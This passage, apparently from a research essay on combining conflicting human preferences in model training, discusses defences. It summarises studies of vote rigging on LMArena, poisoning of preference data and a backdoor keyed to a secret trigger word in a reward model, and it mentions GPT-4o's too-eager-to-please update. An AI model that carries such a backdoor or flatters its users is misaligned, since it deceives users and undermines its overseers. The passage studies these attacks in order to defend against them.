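Step 5 compares a bad result with what pooled training would have given. If group 1 lies under maximin, the policy becomes A and group 2 gets 1, the same as under honest pooled training, so the lie only removes the benefit of maximin. But the comparison should allow lies under both methods, because under pooled training group 2 could have got 4 by falsely ranking B first.

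The thresholds in step 6 could limit how much a group of a given size may gain and set a minimum that every other group must keep under attack. Suppose a developer chooses the product and requires that group 2 keep at least half of its improvement over honest pooled training. Group 2's utility is 4 under the product and 1 under pooled training, so its utility under attack must be at least 2.5. The product fails this test if the developer must pick one response, because group 1's lie reduces group 2's utility to 1. It also fails narrowly if lotteries are allowed, because group 1's most effective lie from the earlier analysis leaves group 2 with a utility of about 2.3. The developer should write the thresholds down before running the test, or it will be tempted to choose ones that the rule passes.

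For step 7, we suggest a standing panel of people whose identities the developer has checked and whose answers never enter training. If live feedback on religious replies shifts and the panel's answers don't, the cause is probably a change in who is giving feedback. With 1,000 comparisons from each source, the two would rarely differ by chance by more than about four percentage points. The developer can then check whether the new feedback comes from accounts that share a device, a payment method or a creation date. Linked accounts aren't proof of lying, because a church might encourage its members to rate replies and they might all do so honestly.

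### Simulated attacks on leaderboards

Vote rigging on LMArena is the best-studied form of organised manipulation. LMArena's scores work like a reward model's, except that they rank language models instead of responses.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, added dishonest votes to an offline copy of the leaderboard. Simple text classifiers could recognise most models' replies with over 95% accuracy, so hiding the models' names gave little protection. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took about 3,100 votes. But the simulated attacker voted only when that model seemed to be present, so casting those votes required going through about 206,000 contests. Limits on how often each person can vote would make this slow.

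Attackers can change their target model's rank by voting in contests between two other models, because all Bradley–Terry scores are estimated together. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using about 1.7 million historical votes. Adding 20,000 dishonest votes raised a model by about ten places when the attacker voted in every contest, compared with four when it voted only in those involving its target. Hundreds of votes were enough for smaller gains. Discarding votes that contradicted past results cut a gain of about ten places to six or seven. A detector of unusual voting patterns lost most of its accuracy once attackers mixed in some ordinary votes.

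Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, studied a smaller set of just over 100,000 votes on 55 models. Dishonest votes could raise a model two or three places even when they made up fewer than 2% of the total, and the largest gain was 20 places. Two other methods need no false votes. One is to submit copies of a well-chosen rival, and the other is to send prompts of a kind that the favoured model handles well. Each method raised some models by up to 15 places, and together they moved one model up 45 places.

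The result about prompts shows a gap in the test described above. A group could send thousands of prompts about grief and rate every reply honestly, and its views would gain weight without any misreport for the search to find. The developer should therefore also test what happens when one group supplies far more prompts on one topic. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into categories and giving each category equal weight. To counter copies, they propose giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

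A change of 15 places can reflect a small change in score, because the models that moved most easily were just below a cluster with nearly equal scores. The corresponding change in a reward model could also be small, though training with a large β could magnify it.

### Simulated attacks on training data

A more direct test is whether false ratings can change a model that other people use. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and rate replies. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, 10% of them from this user. In multiple-choice tests, the model then chose a false claim about an invented animal between 51% and 65% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

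Invented facts had no effect on open-ended answers at ordinary volumes. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. For insecure programming habits, however, the original 10% was enough to affect 60% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already does is easier than overturning what it knows. If so, disputes over tone or religion may be closer to the easier case, since a model can already write both secular and religious replies.

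The two lines of research seem to conflict on whether more honest data help protect against manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, an attack's success depended mainly on the absolute number of malicious examples. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without an attack.

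The likely explanation is that honest votes on a leaderboard affect the same scores as dishonest ones, while most ordinary feedback to a chatbot is unrelated to the attacker's topic. A developer should therefore scale the simulated attack to the number of honest comparisons on each topic rather than to the whole dataset, since a model with millions of ratings may have only a few hundred about grief and religion.

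An older experiment shows why overall accuracy is a poor way to detect manipulation. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, corrupted preference data so that a reward model would rank replies wrongly when the prompt contained a secret word. When they corrupted 0.5% of the data, a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on those prompts fell from 73.3% to 42.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts rose slightly. A 13-billion-parameter model was no more resistant.

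### Training that tolerates corrupted data

One defence is to prove how much damage an attacker of a given strength could do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops these proofs, called certificates, for attackers who watch the training and adapt to it. It applies them to a reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and correctness. The model is a weighted sum of features from BERT, an older language model, so the method does not yet cover a full training pipeline.

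A cruder defence is to cap each account's influence. If one account supplies 500 of 10,000 comparisons and the developer counts only 20 of them, the account's share falls from 5% to about 0.2%. This does nothing against an organiser who uses 25 accounts and keeps each within the cap.

Some other robust methods give less weight to data that differ from the rest. They can't easily distinguish an attack from a small group with unusual preferences. Developers often adopt maximin or Nash welfare to protect such groups.

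### What people have actually done

All these attacks took place in simulations or on research models. None of the studies documents an organised group steering a deployed model through preference labels. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders rarely see a company's feedback data and would struggle to recognise such a case.

Two real events partly resemble an organised group manipulating preference data. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch. The company said a coordinated attack by some users had led Tay to post offensive messages. Those users influenced Tay through conversation, not preference labels. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too eager to please. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. Those ratings affected a deployed model, but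 no organised group was involved.

On leaderboards, the documented dispute is about companies entering models selectively, not voters casting false votes. Cohere, an AI company, reported that Meta had privately tested as many as 27 models on LMArena in one month, which would let a company choose its best result to publish. LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it would state explicitly that all providers may test several versions before release. It also said that fresh votes quickly remove the resulting bias.

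The operator said in early 2025, in a note published with the study by Huang and colleagues, that it knew of no attempts at vote rigging. Betting does give people a motive. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* put trading on AI prediction markets at around $20 million in August 2025, and some bettors follow LMArena closely. One person has claimed online to have rigged votes to win such bets, but the claim is unverified, and the operator replied that its defences filter out such votes.

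### Screening annotators without removing dissent

Developers who use ratings from the public need some way to discard careless ones. With paid annotators, they can insert questions with known answers or repeat a question later. Neither is practical when users write their own prompts. *Users as Annotators*, the 2025 paper that infers care from how often a user prefers the stronger of two models, assumes that

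P(user chooses the stronger model's reply) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose that reply, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. An expectation–maximisation algorithm, like the one for finding groups of annotators, estimates how attentiveness varies among users. The developer then keeps only the ratings of users who seem attentive.

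The formula depends only on the product of η and μ − ½, so a user's choices alone don't determine η and μ separately. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly inattentive with μ = 1. The method's main analysis therefore assumes that μ is the same for everyone and that the developer knows it, perhaps from a few dozen comparisons labelled by its own staff.

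Under that assumption, the method could remove honest dissent. Suppose attentive members of group 1 choose the stronger model 70% of the time, but attentive members of group 2 do so only 55% of the time because that model's replies are more secular. Using μ = 0.7 for everyone, the method would estimate an attentiveness of 0.25 for group 2.

For example, if the developer keeps only users who chose the stronger model in at least 13 of 20 comparisons, it would exclude about 87% of people who click at random. It would also exclude 23% of group 1 and 75% of group 2, even though everyone in both groups answered carefully. Group 2's share of the remaining honest users would fall from 40% to 18%.

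Estimating a separate μ for each cluster of users would help, and *Users as Annotators* suggests this when users' prompts differ, but clustering can treat careless answers as real preferences. It is safer to judge attentiveness only on questions where the groups have no reason to disagree, such as whether a reply gives the right helpline number. The developer should also compare removal rates across groups and apply the welfare rule with and without screening. If the chosen policy changes, the result depends on whose preferences the screening removed.

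### What laboratories disclose

*Users as Annotators* notes that ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies and asks which they prefer. We can't tell from this how much weight each user's choice carries in training. Companies have described their public-input exercises in more detail, but most of those exercises concern written principles rather than everyday ratings.

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI system should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them through Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. The organisers favoured statements with high "group-aware consensus", a score found by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. A statement with 60% support in both of two groups scores 0.36, while one with 90% in one group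 and 30% in the other scores 0.27.

This is close to Nash welfare with groups counting equally, so it has similar strengths and weaknesses. It favours compromise, but a bloc of participants that Polis recognised as a separate group could defeat a statement by voting against it. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. The model performed about as well as one trained on the company's own principles and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

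In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025, it asked over 1,000 people around the world to judge replies to contested prompts and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages that participants disagreed with and declined or postponed other changes.

In both exercises, the company chose the participants and decided what to do with the results. Recruiting participants makes an exercise harder to flood with fake accounts than a public feedback button. But OpenAI kept the right to decline changes, so its participants lacked the binding authority that Coyne describes. The exercises also don't show how either company combines conflicting ratings from ordinary users, so an outsider can't run this section's test on the rule that shapes a deployed model.
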